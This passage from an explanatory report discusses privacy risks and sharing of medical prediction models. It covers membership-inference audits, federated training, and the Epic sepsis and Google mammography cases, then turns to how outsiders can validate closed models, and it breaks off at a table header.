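Another approach is to train many "teacher" models, each on a separate part of the patient data. The teachers vote on how to label a set of public images, and the developer adds noise to the vote counts, trains a "student" model on the resulting labels, and shares only the student. Hotchkiss and colleagues say this usually reduces accuracy less than adding noise during training, but it requires suitable public data.

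If a patient withdraws after training, the surest way to remove their influence is to retrain the model without their records. This is practical for a model that takes as little compute to train as Merlin. For a model that takes more, the developer can divide the patients into ten groups in advance, train a separate model on each and average the models' predictions. After a withdrawal, the developer then has to retrain only one of the ten. Faster methods adjust the existing weights to remove a record's influence, but it is hard to prove that they have worked. Someone with both the old and new versions might identify the deleted patient by comparing them.

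### Why federated training does not protect the finished model

In federated training, several hospitals build one model without pooling their records. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) tried this with 122,251 intensive care stays from three US health systems. Each system trained a copy of the model on its own patients and sent the weights to a central server. The server averaged them and returned the result for the next round.

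After ten rounds, the better of two averaging methods came within 0.010 to 0.019 AUC of a model trained on the pooled records. Overall, it did no better than models that each system trained on all its own data, so it mainly helped hospitals with few patients. Local models became competitive after roughly 3,000 training examples.

Federated training protects the records while the hospitals build the model, since they don't have to pool them in a central database that thieves could steal. But the finished weights still contain what the model learned from every hospital's patients. Membership inference uses the model's predictions, so where the records were stored makes no difference. Knolle and colleagues state that federated training provides no protection against their attacks.

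Federated learning may create new opportunities for leaks. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct records from the updates that hospitals exchange, and every participating hospital receives a copy of the weights, so more parties could leak them. Hospitals can reduce the leakage by adding differential privacy, though this usually makes the model less accurate.

### Leakage audits before export

Staff at secure research environments have long checked the tables and graphs that researchers want to take out, looking for problems such as a cell that describes only two patients. They cannot inspect a model's weights in the same way. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) reported that the environments it studied had no mature process for checking AI models and relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

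*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents SACRO-ML, free software designed to fill this gap. Its first part warns researchers about risky settings before they train a model. For instance, the default settings for a decision tree allow a final branch to contain a single patient, so a prediction may depend on that person alone. The environment's operator sets limits on such settings, and on ε, in a file that researchers cannot edit. The software also detects when someone changes a setting without retraining the model.

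Its second part runs attacks on the trained model. One attack uses the likelihood comparison described earlier. A worst-case version is trained on the model's actual predictions and the correct answers about who was in the training data, an advantage no outsider would have. Smith and colleagues include it because nobody can control which new attacks people will use after a release.

A further test, attribute inference, assumes the attacker has a patient's record with one item missing. The software tries every possible value for that item and picks the one that makes the model most confident, or gives no answer if the result is unclear. It then divides its success rate on training records by its success rate on other records. If it correctly fills in smoking status for 12% of training records and 8% of the others, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests the model is leaking information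 about individuals, whereas equal success would reflect general medical patterns.

An audit measures leakage in the actual model, but it cannot rule out a better attack. Even SACRO-ML's worst-case test gives only an estimate, while the limit from differential privacy holds for every possible attack. The test also looks for one rule that separates members from non-members in a single model, so it could miss a patient whose exposure becomes clear only when many models are trained with and without that patient's records. Custodians of sensitive datasets should therefore ask for patient-level results as well as an overall score.

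#### How the audits work in practice

HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes the procedure at the University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre. Researchers complete a form about their model, and a technical expert attacks it with full access to the weights. The centre bases its decision on the worst-case results and may refuse the export. The centre also asks for the size of the model file, which is useful because a file nearly as large as the dataset could contain the records themselves.

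The Eastern England Secure Data Environment has a similar procedure. DARE UK's *VISTA* reports that the environment piloted SACRO-ML with sample models. Under its *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026), staff use the test results to decide whether a model can leave, needs revision or is too risky to release.

Some types of model, including the support vector machine, store training records in the model file, so anyone with the file has those records and a simulated attack is unnecessary. *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025) recommends anonymising the training data for such models or allowing only controlled queries. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the level of checking to how likely an attack is and how severe a leak could be.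 Under this approach, a model trained on a cancer cohort would face stricter tests than one trained on a broad population.

Hotchkiss and colleagues score risk by adding up points for the type of data, the type of model, the form of release, the privacy techniques and any failed attacks. In their example, a model that fails the membership inference test is still rated "medium risk". Adding points lets good marks elsewhere offset direct evidence of a leak. It would be safer to refuse open release after a serious failure, whatever the total.

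In the same workshops, custodians ranked simulated attacks as the most important of six considerations for release, and agreements and licences as the least important. That ranking makes sense for leaks of training data. But a model can pass every privacy test and still help an insurer predict applicants' illnesses, and only access controls or an agreement address that kind of misuse.

### Which control reduces which risk

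| Control | Risk it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted queries | Copying or altering the weights; continued use by people the host has blocked | Membership inference through ordinary queries |
| Rate limits | Mass searches, imitation of the model and other attacks that need many queries | A single query about one person |
| Coarser outputs | Membership inference from small differences in confidence | Attacks that use many altered copies of a record |
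| Query logs | Repeated misuse that follows a visible pattern | A query that looks like normal care |
| Weights kept in a secure research environment | Uncontrolled copying and unapproved uses | Records hidden in approved exports |
| Pseudonymised training text | Names and addresses in leaked text | Missed names, recognisable medical histories and membership inference |
| Patient-level differential privacy with a small ε | Membership inference and extraction, including by new methods | Harmful use of accurate predictions; lower accuracy, especially for rare diseases |
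| Shareable copy trained on synthetic records | Direct memorisation of real records by the released model | Real records that the generator copied |
| Deletion of learned data | Continued influence of a patient who has withdrawn | Copies that others already hold |
| Federated training | Theft from a central database of patient records | Every attack on the finished model |
| Leakage audit before export | Release of a model with detectable leaks | Future attacks, and exposed patients whom the tests miss |

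## What does science lose when weights and derived data cannot be shared?

If staff refuse to let a model leave a secure research environment, or its developer decides not to share it, other scientists start with only the published paper. How much of the paper they can check depends on what else they can get.

| Check | What it needs | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same analysis | The original records, the data split, the code and the software it ran on | Programming errors and misreported figures stay hidden |
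| Repeating the study on new patients | Rules for choosing patients, label definitions, code mappings and training settings | Nobody can interpret a different result |
| External validation | The weights, or an interface to the model, and the code that prepares its inputs | Outsiders can test only an imitation of the model |

A model can become part of the software behind another study, as Dunn, Schultz and Musser (2026) point out in *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses*. Suppose researchers use a hosted language model to read clinical notes and label the patients who had pneumonia. If the host later changes or retires the model, nobody can reliably reproduce those labels, even from the same notes. Dunn and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 2,500 web services for biological data, in which about a quarter had disappeared. Downloadable software can fail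 too, and in a test they cite, 28% of 98 published tools could not be installed.

### A rebuilt model that does worse

Suppose a paper reports that a model predicts heart failure with an AUC of 0.85. The developers describe their method but do not share the weights. A second team follows the description, trains a model on its own hospital's records and gets 0.79.

The gap could be due to chance. If each hospital tested its model on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 developed heart failure, the scores of two equally good models would differ by 0.06 or more about one time in ten. With ten times as many patients at each hospital, chance would not plausibly explain the gap. The second team can check this using the patient numbers in the paper.

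If the difference is not due to chance, outcomes at the second hospital may be harder to predict. The team may have prepared the records differently, or trained the model badly because the paper left out a setting. Or the original 0.85 may be wrong, for instance because some test patients were also in the training data. All these explanations fit the two published numbers equally well.

Two further tests would separate most of them. The figures below are idealised, since a real gap often has several causes.

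| Explanation | Original model on the second hospital's patients | Rebuilt model on the original test patients |
|---|---|---|
| The second hospital's patients are harder to predict | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| The rebuilt model is worse | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Overlap between training and test patients inflated the original score | 0.79 | 0.79 |

When a team rebuilds a published model and it scores lower on the team's own patients than the paper reported, the original weights let the team check whether its training was at fault. It can run the original model on the same patients and compare the scores. If both models score equally low, the team still can't tell whether its patients' outcomes are harder to predict or the published score was inflated. To find out, it needs to test the rebuilt model on the original test records, or have someone who holds them do so.

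Badly prepared records can lower a model's score, just as patients whose outcomes are harder to predict can. A model that expects blood glucose in millimoles per litre will do poorly on values in milligrams per decilitre, whoever the patients are. The team can rule this out by preparing its records with the developers' own code, if they have published it. Without the code, the weights or the test records, the team can still publish its result of 0.79, but if the developers reply that the team didn't build their model properly, nobody can show who is right.

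### Definitions, labels and splits

The derived data that developers withhold can matter as much as the weights. Health records seldom state who had a disease and when it began, so researchers must infer this from test results, prescriptions and diagnosis codes.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's results depend on the definition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team tested a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic record software, on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored the same predictions against three established definitions.

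| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Judging hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Changing the labels alone moved the AUC by 0.09, more than the whole gap in the heart failure example. The AUC for Sepsis-3 also fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the team counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, a common step when sepsis is suspected. Other scientists therefore learn little from an AUC for "sepsis" reported without an exact definition and time of onset.

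Studies are also hard to reproduce when the rules for choosing patients are unclear. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* describes an attempt to rebuild 28 studies that predicted deaths in MIMIC, a database of intensive care records available to all approved researchers. Even with the raw data, the rebuilt group of patients differed in size from the published one by more than 25% for more than half of the studies, because the published criteria for including patients were unclear.

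Code mappings are tables that translate one hospital's records into the inputs a model expects. Dutta and colleagues had to match each input of Epic's model to an item in their own records before they could train it locally. They also assumed that patients with no oxygen entry were breathing ordinary air. That is a sensible choice, but another team could easily make a different one and so give the model different data.

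Rules for selecting patients, label definitions and code mappings describe methods and contain no patient records, so privacy is rarely a good reason to withhold them. The labels themselves and the lists of patients in the training and test data do refer to individuals, but developers can still share them with researchers who have access to the same records. This sometimes requires the custodian's help. For example, UK Biobank gives each project its own participant identifiers, so one project can't use another's list until UK Biobank translates it.

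### Epic's sepsis model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is the best-documented case of a closed model that did worse than its developer reported. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. It was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record, and produced a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic built it on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

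*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested one such model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis, and it missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the 843 cases it caught were patients who had not received timely antibiotics, the group an alert could have helped most.

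The Michigan researchers faced the same puzzle as the second team in the heart failure example, but they had the original model running in their own hospital, so they could rule out faulty rebuilding as the cause. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and had set its onset at the time a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

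Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests, so at the low end the model did worse than guessing. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined the published tests of Epic's models, five of which had more than one study.

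| What Epic's model predicts | Epic's AUC | Combined AUC in outside tests | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

Some of these gaps come from differences in the patients studied. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer, and it is harder to rank patients who are all seriously ill. The third covered 215,731 older adults and found 0.82, which is closer to Epic's figure. For readmission, three hospitals linked to Duke University got 0.72 to 0.76, about what Epic reported, while a study of patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home got 0.51. The sepsis gap is harder to explain this way. Patel and colleagues' 11 sets of results for that model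 all came from general hospital inpatients, and the highest was 0.72.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. It addressed several of the criticisms, although none of these studies shows that the criticism caused the change. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Across sites, the AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own range for the new version was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outside researchers broadly confirmed the company's figures.

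The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The test at Michigan also left out 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour, before the blood count the model needs. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

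The Epic case is a stronger argument for access to a working model than for publishing weights. The Michigan researchers could find the fault without downloading anything because their hospital was a customer, and they were free to publish what they found. But scientists elsewhere could not have done the same, and the Michigan results came three years after the model's release. Outsiders also have trouble finding out what Epic has measured. Its descriptions of its models require a customer's login, and Wong and colleagues cite an online meeting with two people at Epic as the source of the company's figures for the new version.

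Publishing the weights of the first version would have been easy. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, recommend models that use few inputs, partly because people can follow how such models reach a prediction. The weights of a logistic regression can often fit in a printed table. The privacy risk would probably have been small too, since logistic regression memorised the least of the three model types that Knolle and colleagues compared. But each hospital that trains the second version on local records has its own model, so outsiders would learn little from Epic's weights about the copy in any one hospital.

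### The dispute over Google's mammography model

In January 2020, Scott McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in *Nature* that their model missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than radiologists had on screening mammograms from about 26,000 women in the UK and 3,000 in the US. They did not release the code or the weights.

Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in the same journal that October, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They argued that the description omitted settings another team would need to train the model, and that a written description was not enough without code. They also pointed to existing tools for sharing code and models. In an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Haibe-Kains called the original paper "a very exciting study that has nothing to do with science",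 but added that the complaint was about a trend of several years, not this study in particular.

McKinney and colleagues replied that the training code depended heavily on Google's internal software and hardware, and they published more technical detail so that others could rebuild the method with public tools. They did not own the mammograms. Researchers could apply for the British ones, but the licence for the American ones did not allow sharing. The team said they withheld the model because nobody had settled who was liable if an openly available medical model harmed a patient, developers needed a sustainable business to pay for such work, and weights might expose information about the training data.

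The reply is weakest on the code, because code that runs only on Google's computers would still have shown other scientists which steps the developers took. Extra written detail helps a team rebuild the model, but it doesn't solve the problem of the 0.85 and the 0.79.

The privacy argument has gained strength since 2020. Knolle and colleagues audited mammography models and found that images with findings suspicious of cancer were heavily over-represented among the most exposed records. The audit did not cover Google's model and does not show that it leaked, but its developers had reason to test it before release. The commercial argument is honest, but it conflicts with the scientific claim. A company may keep a product secret, and readers then have to take its published accuracy largely on trust.

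Other researchers responded by making models easier to compare. *Meta-repository of screening mammography classifiers* (2021) collects mammography models, with software that sets up each one, runs it on a chosen dataset and calculates the same measures for all. It cites an unreproducible breast cancer study as part of the problem. It also notes that the most popular public mammography datasets were small and outdated, so researchers with good private data had the most to gain from the repository. Such a repository can test only the models that developers contribute.

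### How often developers share

In 2023, Michael Wornow and colleagues reviewed 84 models for clinical text and coded health records in *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models for electronic health records*. They found that developers of models for coded records had seldom published the weights, so anyone who wanted to use or check such a model usually had to train a new one. Stanford released its own record models, under terms that users must sign, partly to address this problem.

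The newest survey of weights, by Alkaeed and colleagues, covers too few health-record models to show whether the practice has changed since 2023.

There is more evidence about code sharing. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* reviewed 371 studies of models for cancer scans. In 65 of them (17.5%), the developers shared at least part of their code or offered it on request. The review reports an improvement over time, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rate was 15.8% among the 171 studies from 2017 to 2023, which leaves 38 of the other 200, or 19%. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding*, a review of models that assign diagnosis codes to clinical notes, also found that many studies provided no code and that only a small proportion were fully reproducible.

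Patient privacy doesn't easily explain these low rates. Code normally contains no patient data, although UK Biobank users have accidentally uploaded records along with it. In the survey by Alkaeed and colleagues, 42 of the 45 models had full weights available, with or without a gate, but only about 12 had full training code. If developers withheld material only to protect patients, code would be much more common than weights. The survey covers only well-documented models, so its rates can't be compared directly with those in the cancer review.

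### Privacy reasons and commercial reasons

*Pragmatic considerations for fostering reproducible research in artificial intelligence* lists patient privacy, financial investment and intellectual property as separate interests that developers may need to protect. Papers often combine them in a single sentence about restrictions, but readers can partly separate them by asking whether the withheld item could reveal anything about a patient.

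| Item | Could it reveal a patient? | Is there a commercial reason to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient rules, label definitions and code mappings | Hardly ever | Sometimes, if they took long to develop |
| Training and evaluation code | Only if records are left in the files | Yes |
| Labels, data splits and predictions for each patient | Yes | Sometimes |
| Embeddings | Often | Yes |
| Weights | Sometimes, as a leakage audit may show | Yes, often the strongest |

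A few developers state the commercial reason. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning approaches for differentiating thyroid nodules with calcification*, trained models to tell benign from malignant lumps on ultrasound images. They withhold the images for privacy, but say they keep the code private "in order not to compromise potential commercialization" of their system. They do offer the weights and the code for running the models to researchers who ask, and promise an answer within a week. The Roche-funded pathology study described earlier cites only proprietary restrictions.

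The thyroid paper also shows why someone might need to ask for the labels and evaluation code. It reports 35 benign and 50 malignant lumps in its test set. Sensitivity normally means the share of malignant lumps that a model catches, so it should be a whole number of fiftieths here. But the best model's sensitivity is 0.914, which is 32 out of 35, and the other models' figures fit the same pattern. The developers seem to have either treated "benign" as the finding to detect or swapped the two counts. One model has a reported sensitivity of 1.000, which a reader would take to mean that it missed no cancers. If the counts are right, it missed 5 of the 50. The labels and code would settle the question in minutes.

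In many cases both motives are plausible, and outsiders can't tell which one led to the decision. A 2026 paper in *npj Artificial Intelligence* calls withholding health data and models in this way "data-hugging", and makes a case against Apple's models for wearable devices. Apple trained models of this kind on pulse and heart recordings from about 141,000 people in its Heart and Movement Study. Other scientists can buy the same watches, but few could recruit that many wearers, so rebuilding such a model is not a realistic way to check it.

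Privacy is a good reason for Apple not to publish the recordings, because joining a study does not mean agreeing to public release. It is a weaker reason to withhold the weights. Wang and colleagues found the least leakage from heart-recording models trained on large, diverse groups, and Apple's group is large. An audit could show whether a few participants were still exposed. Apple also sells the watches, so it would have a commercial reason to withhold the models even if the audit found no exposure.

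Commercial secrecy can still benefit patients, because a company that expects no income from a model is unlikely to pay for the clinical trials and regulatory approval needed to bring it into hospitals. This argument is strongest for the weights of a finished product. It hardly applies to a label definition or a patient count, which a competitor could not sell but other scientists need to understand the published result.

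### Duplicated work and unequal access

When developers withhold a model, other teams that need one have to build their own. Computing may be the smallest expense. Merlin took about 160 hours to train on one graphics processor, which would cost under $500 at an assumed $3 an hour. Its developers also checked 25,494 scans and reports by hand for personal information. At an assumed two minutes each, that would take one person about 850 hours, or roughly half a year of work. Ten teams repeating the process would spend about 8,500 hours on checking alone. Merlin's weights are public, so other teams can start from those instead.

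Some of this duplication is useful, because a team that builds its own model from new patients also tests whether the original finding holds. Downloading the weights would not test that. But effort is wasted when teams rebuild a model only because they want to use it. Each rebuilt model may also memorise some patient records from its own hospital, so keeping one model private can increase the number of models that need protecting.

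Not every hospital has enough data to build its own model. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends training the second version of its sepsis model on at least 35,000 local encounters. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000, from only five months. But its two smallest hospitals, both in a US category for small rural hospitals, had 11,215 visits between them in the five and a half months of Dutta and colleagues' study. At that rate, one such hospital would need nearly three years to reach 35,000 on its own. An independent rural hospital could not draw on data from a larger group, as these two could.

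Some tasks need fewer training examples. In the study by Burkhart and colleagues, models trained in a single health system became competitive after roughly 3,000 examples, so a medium-sized hospital may not need anyone else's weights. For a rare disease, though, even a large hospital may not have enough cases.

Gated access can widen these differences. A university hospital usually has a lawyer to review a data use agreement, an office to sign it and staff with the required ethics training. A clinic in a poor country may have none of these and may still keep its records on paper. It could run a downloaded model on modest equipment, but it would still have to test the model on its own patients, because a model can lose accuracy at other sites, as Merlin did. If it buys a closed model instead, it will probably have to rely on accuracy figures from richer hospitals whose patients are very different.

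## How can outsiders check a model they cannot download?

Developers and data custodians can arrange for outsiders to test a closed model without publishing its weights, so a clinic that buys the model need not rely only on the seller's accuracy figures. How much a test proves depends on who runs it and how much of the model and the records they can see.

### Moving the model to other records

Developers can run an external validation themselves and publish the scores. To test Delphi-2M, Shmatko and colleagues used Danish national registries covering 1.93 million people aged 50 to 80. They converted older Danish diagnosis codes into the ones the model uses, kept only the first record of each disease and removed codes that UK Biobank did not contain. The registry data lacked body mass index, smoking and drinking, so they left those inputs blank. They gave the model each person's history up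 to 1 January 2016 and compared its predictions with the diseases that first appeared in 2017. Skipping 2016 made the test harder because it excluded diagnoses that doctors were already close to making.

The average AUC was 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in a similar test on 471,057 UK Biobank participants. The figure of 0.76 usually given for Delphi-2M comes from predictions without such a gap. The model tended to predict the same diseases well in both countries, with a correlation of 0.76. The UK score may be slightly too high because the training data included earlier records from most of the UK participants.

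A loss of 0.02 is small compared with the loss for many models. When Burkhart and colleagues moved models between three US health systems, models that learn to predict the next event in a record, as Delphi-2M does, lost 0.025 on average, while a conventional model lost 0.079. Their patients were all in intensive care, so this is only a rough guide.

The Danish test is good evidence that Delphi-2M learned more than the peculiarities of one British cohort. But the testers were co-authors of the original paper, and an AUC cannot show why a model ranks patients well. Shmatko and colleagues found that Delphi-2M had partly learned how UK Biobank collects its data. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher on average in people who had any other hospital record. Part of that difference arises because sick people go to hospital, but part reflects missing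 records. The developers found the problem by comparing predictions with the source of each record, which cannot be done with the Danish score alone.

How testers prepare the new records also affects which errors they can find. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) describes HealthFormer, which its developers applied with frozen weights to four outside cohorts. HealthFormer sorts each measurement into ranges, and the developers reset the ranges to fit each cohort. If everyone in a new cohort had blood pressure 10 points higher, the same share of people would still fall into the top range. The test could show whether the model ranks people correctly, but it might miss an error that depends on the actual level.

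Some outside datasets don't record the outcome a model predicts. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that was tested unchanged on two outside datasets. Its AUCs for kidney disease were 0.694 and 0.668. Its predictions of metastatic cancer could be checked in only one dataset, because the other has no codes for it.

#### Testing a substitute

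Developers can also offer outsiders a substitute for the model. A version of Delphi-2M trained only on artificial life histories reached an average AUC of 0.74 on real UK Biobank participants, against about 0.76 for the original, though the loss could be larger for rare diseases. Testing the substitute would not settle whether the original has a particular fault. The substitute could inherit a bias from the artificial histories, but it would probably not contain every individual record that the original had memorised.

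Outsiders can build a substitute for Delphi-2M, but it is much weaker. Delphi's public code comes with a small artificial dataset, and Shmatko and colleagues warn that it is only for testing the code and that nobody should use the resulting model for research. Duarte, Bhawsar and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease*, trained a version on 7,144 of these artificial records and made it run in a web browser. They needed no help beyond the published documentation, so their work is a useful check of the code. But they say their model is less accurate than the original, so people who try the app learn little about how good Delphi-2M is.

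### Lending the weights to other hospitals

A hospital that signs an access agreement can run the model on its own patients. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) did this with CLMBR-T-base, the gated Stanford model, in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*. They tested it on 37,960 inpatients (median age 7) at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) and 44,055 adults (median age 56) in MIMIC, the Boston hospital dataset.

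They first converted both sets of records to the format the model needs. For each of eight tasks, such as predicting death in hospital or severe anaemia, they trained a simple local classifier on the model's output. They compared the results with those of a conventional model trained entirely on local records.

| Model | Average AUC, SickKids | Average AUC, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional local model | 0.855 | 0.807 |
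| Stanford model, weights unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, trained further on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Chance could explain the gains from using the Stanford model with unchanged weights, but not the gains after further training. At SickKids, most of the gain with unchanged weights came from predicting very low blood sodium, which only 92 of the children had. About 14 of them would have been in the test group. Without that task, the average gain falls from about 0.03 to 0.01. The unchanged Stanford model was also clearly worse than the local one at predicting long hospital stays (0.815 against 0.866).

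The stronger result is that, after further training, the Stanford model needed only 128 labelled patients per task to match the average accuracy of the conventional model trained on all the local data. Its predicted risks were also closer to the observed ones at both hospitals, with an average error of about 0.005 instead of 0.015.

Lending the weights also revealed a problem that a published score would have hidden. The Stanford model ignores codes outside its vocabulary, so at SickKids it processed about half as many events as a model trained there. *PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss, in which a SickKids model moved to MIMIC dropped 69% of events. A second model, which used written descriptions of events instead of fixed codes, did better on 31 of 36 tasks. A low score at a new hospital may therefore mean that the model never received most of the record.

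A SickKids researcher ran all the experiments in the study of the Stanford model, but three of the model's developers were co-authors. The study did not test whether the model was fair to different groups, and SickKids does not routinely record race.

### Bringing the tester to the records

If the weights and records must stay in a secure research environment, outside scientists can apply to work inside it. There they can examine individual errors, compare groups of patients, and change inputs to see how the predictions change.

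An approved UK Biobank researcher could repeat the whole training of Delphi-2M, which took the developers one hour on a single graphics processor. That would check the published result, but not whether the model works elsewhere.

An independent team would have a harder time repeating the Danish test. It would have to apply to the Danish authorities for access to the registry data, which are available only in secure environments. It would also need the weights from UK Biobank and permission to move them to Denmark. The work would depend on both custodians continuing to give researchers access, and UK Biobank closed its platform to all researchers for months in 2026.

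### Sending the test instead of the tester

Custodians can run a test themselves, so that the tester never sees a record. The tester packs the code, and the model if they have it, into a container, a software package that runs the same way on different computers. The custodian runs the container on the records and returns only the scores. Suver, Thorogood and colleagues call this "model-to-data" in *Bringing Code to Data* (2020). One of their examples is the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, in which competing teams analysed more than 640,000 mammograms from over 86,000 people without direct access to the images.

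MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI, extends this to many hospitals. According to *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), each MedPerf benchmark is a set of containers that prepare the data, run reference models and calculate the scores. An administrator must approve the benchmark, and each hospital runs it on its own records.

Model-to-data protects patients well, but it makes a bad score hard to interpret. Suppose the custodian returns an AUC of 0.62 because the records give blood glucose in the wrong unit. The tester cannot open the records to find the error. A small artificial dataset in the same format would help the tester catch such mistakes beforehand, and Delphi's public dataset is suitable for this.

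Suver and colleagues recommend model-to-data only where other forms of sharing are impossible. This approach gives researchers the least freedom and leaves the custodian with the full burden of preparing the data. The custodian can also see the submitted code, which may deter a company from submitting a model it wants to keep secret. A neutral third party that both sides trust could run the test instead.

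### Testing on hidden data

An independent body can keep a set of records that no developer has seen and test every model on it in the same way. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and AI researcher, argued for this before a US congressional committee in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (Obermeyer, 2025). The records should represent the whole population, because developers have trained most current US tools on data from patients near a few academic medical centres. Obermeyer suggested that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could run the tests itself or work with professional societies.

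The American Heart Association is setting up such testing for heart-related AI with Dandelion Health, a company that holds a large health dataset. Obermeyer has a stake in the idea because he co-founded Dandelion, and the testimony contains no test results. The case for testing on hidden data is still sound, because a model cannot score well by memorising patients it has never seen.

Hidden test data are less useful if developers can submit models repeatedly. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance shifts each score independently by about 0.02. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.04 too high. The real effect would be smaller because chance shifts the scores of versions tested on the same patients in similar ways, but the testing body should still limit attempts.

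Even a perfect test of this kind measures only how accurate the predictions are. Obermeyer notes that a randomised trial is needed to learn whether using a model improves patients' health.

### Publishing a run that others can repeat

Developers who can share neither weights nor records can publish their code and patient definitions, then run the same method on a dataset that other scientists can obtain, such as MIMIC. Suppose the method gives an AUC of 0.85 on the private records and 0.80 on MIMIC. Another team that trains a model on MIMIC with the same code should also get about 0.80. If it does but gets a lower score at another hospital, the developers can't easily dismiss that score as the result of a badly built model. The 0.85 remains unconfirmed because nobody outside has tested the private model.

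Stanford's EHRSHOT dataset is suited to checking models that outsiders cannot download. Wornow and colleagues provide the coded records of 6,739 patients, 15 prediction tasks, and a fixed split of the patients into training, validation and test sets, so every team tests its model on the same patients. Unlike MIMIC, EHRSHOT is not limited to patients who visited intensive care or the emergency department.

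EHRSHOT is too small to measure performance precisely on some of its tasks. Only 13 of the 1,255 patients in its coeliac disease test group develop the disease. By a standard formula, a model that scored an AUC of 0.80 with one prediction per patient could plausibly have a true AUC from about 0.65 to 0.95.

Developers also have to adapt their models to EHRSHOT, and each adaptation changes what the score measures. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares a model trained on records from the TriNetX network with Stanford's model. The researchers translated EHRSHOT's codes for the TriNetX model, while Stanford's used the originals. The TriNetX model did better on laboratory tests and lupus and about equally well on most other tasks. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025), which tests a model trained on records from Columbia, leaves out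 the laboratory tasks because the model was not trained on test results. In one comparison, its score comes from an altered version of the model, with more than 5,000 Stanford codes added and all the weights retrained.

Benchmark makers can help even when they are not allowed to share the data. *MedHEB* (2026), a benchmark for medical embeddings, provides lists of test items, scripts and instructions for obtaining each restricted dataset. *A Collection of Innovations in Medical AI for patient records in 2024* (2025) describes MEDS-DEV, a framework for comparing models across datasets that follow a shared record format.

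Another team can also train a similar model on the records of new patients, as Zhu, Weckstein and colleagues (2026) did in *DT-Transformer* with data from a health system. This tests whether the general approach to predicting disease works elsewhere, but it cannot reveal a fault in Delphi-2M's weights.

### Who controls the test

The tester's independence depends on practical arrangements as much as on the method. The table gives the usual position, which a contract can change.

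| Route | Who chooses the tests? | Who pays? | What needs approval? | Can the developer block publication? |
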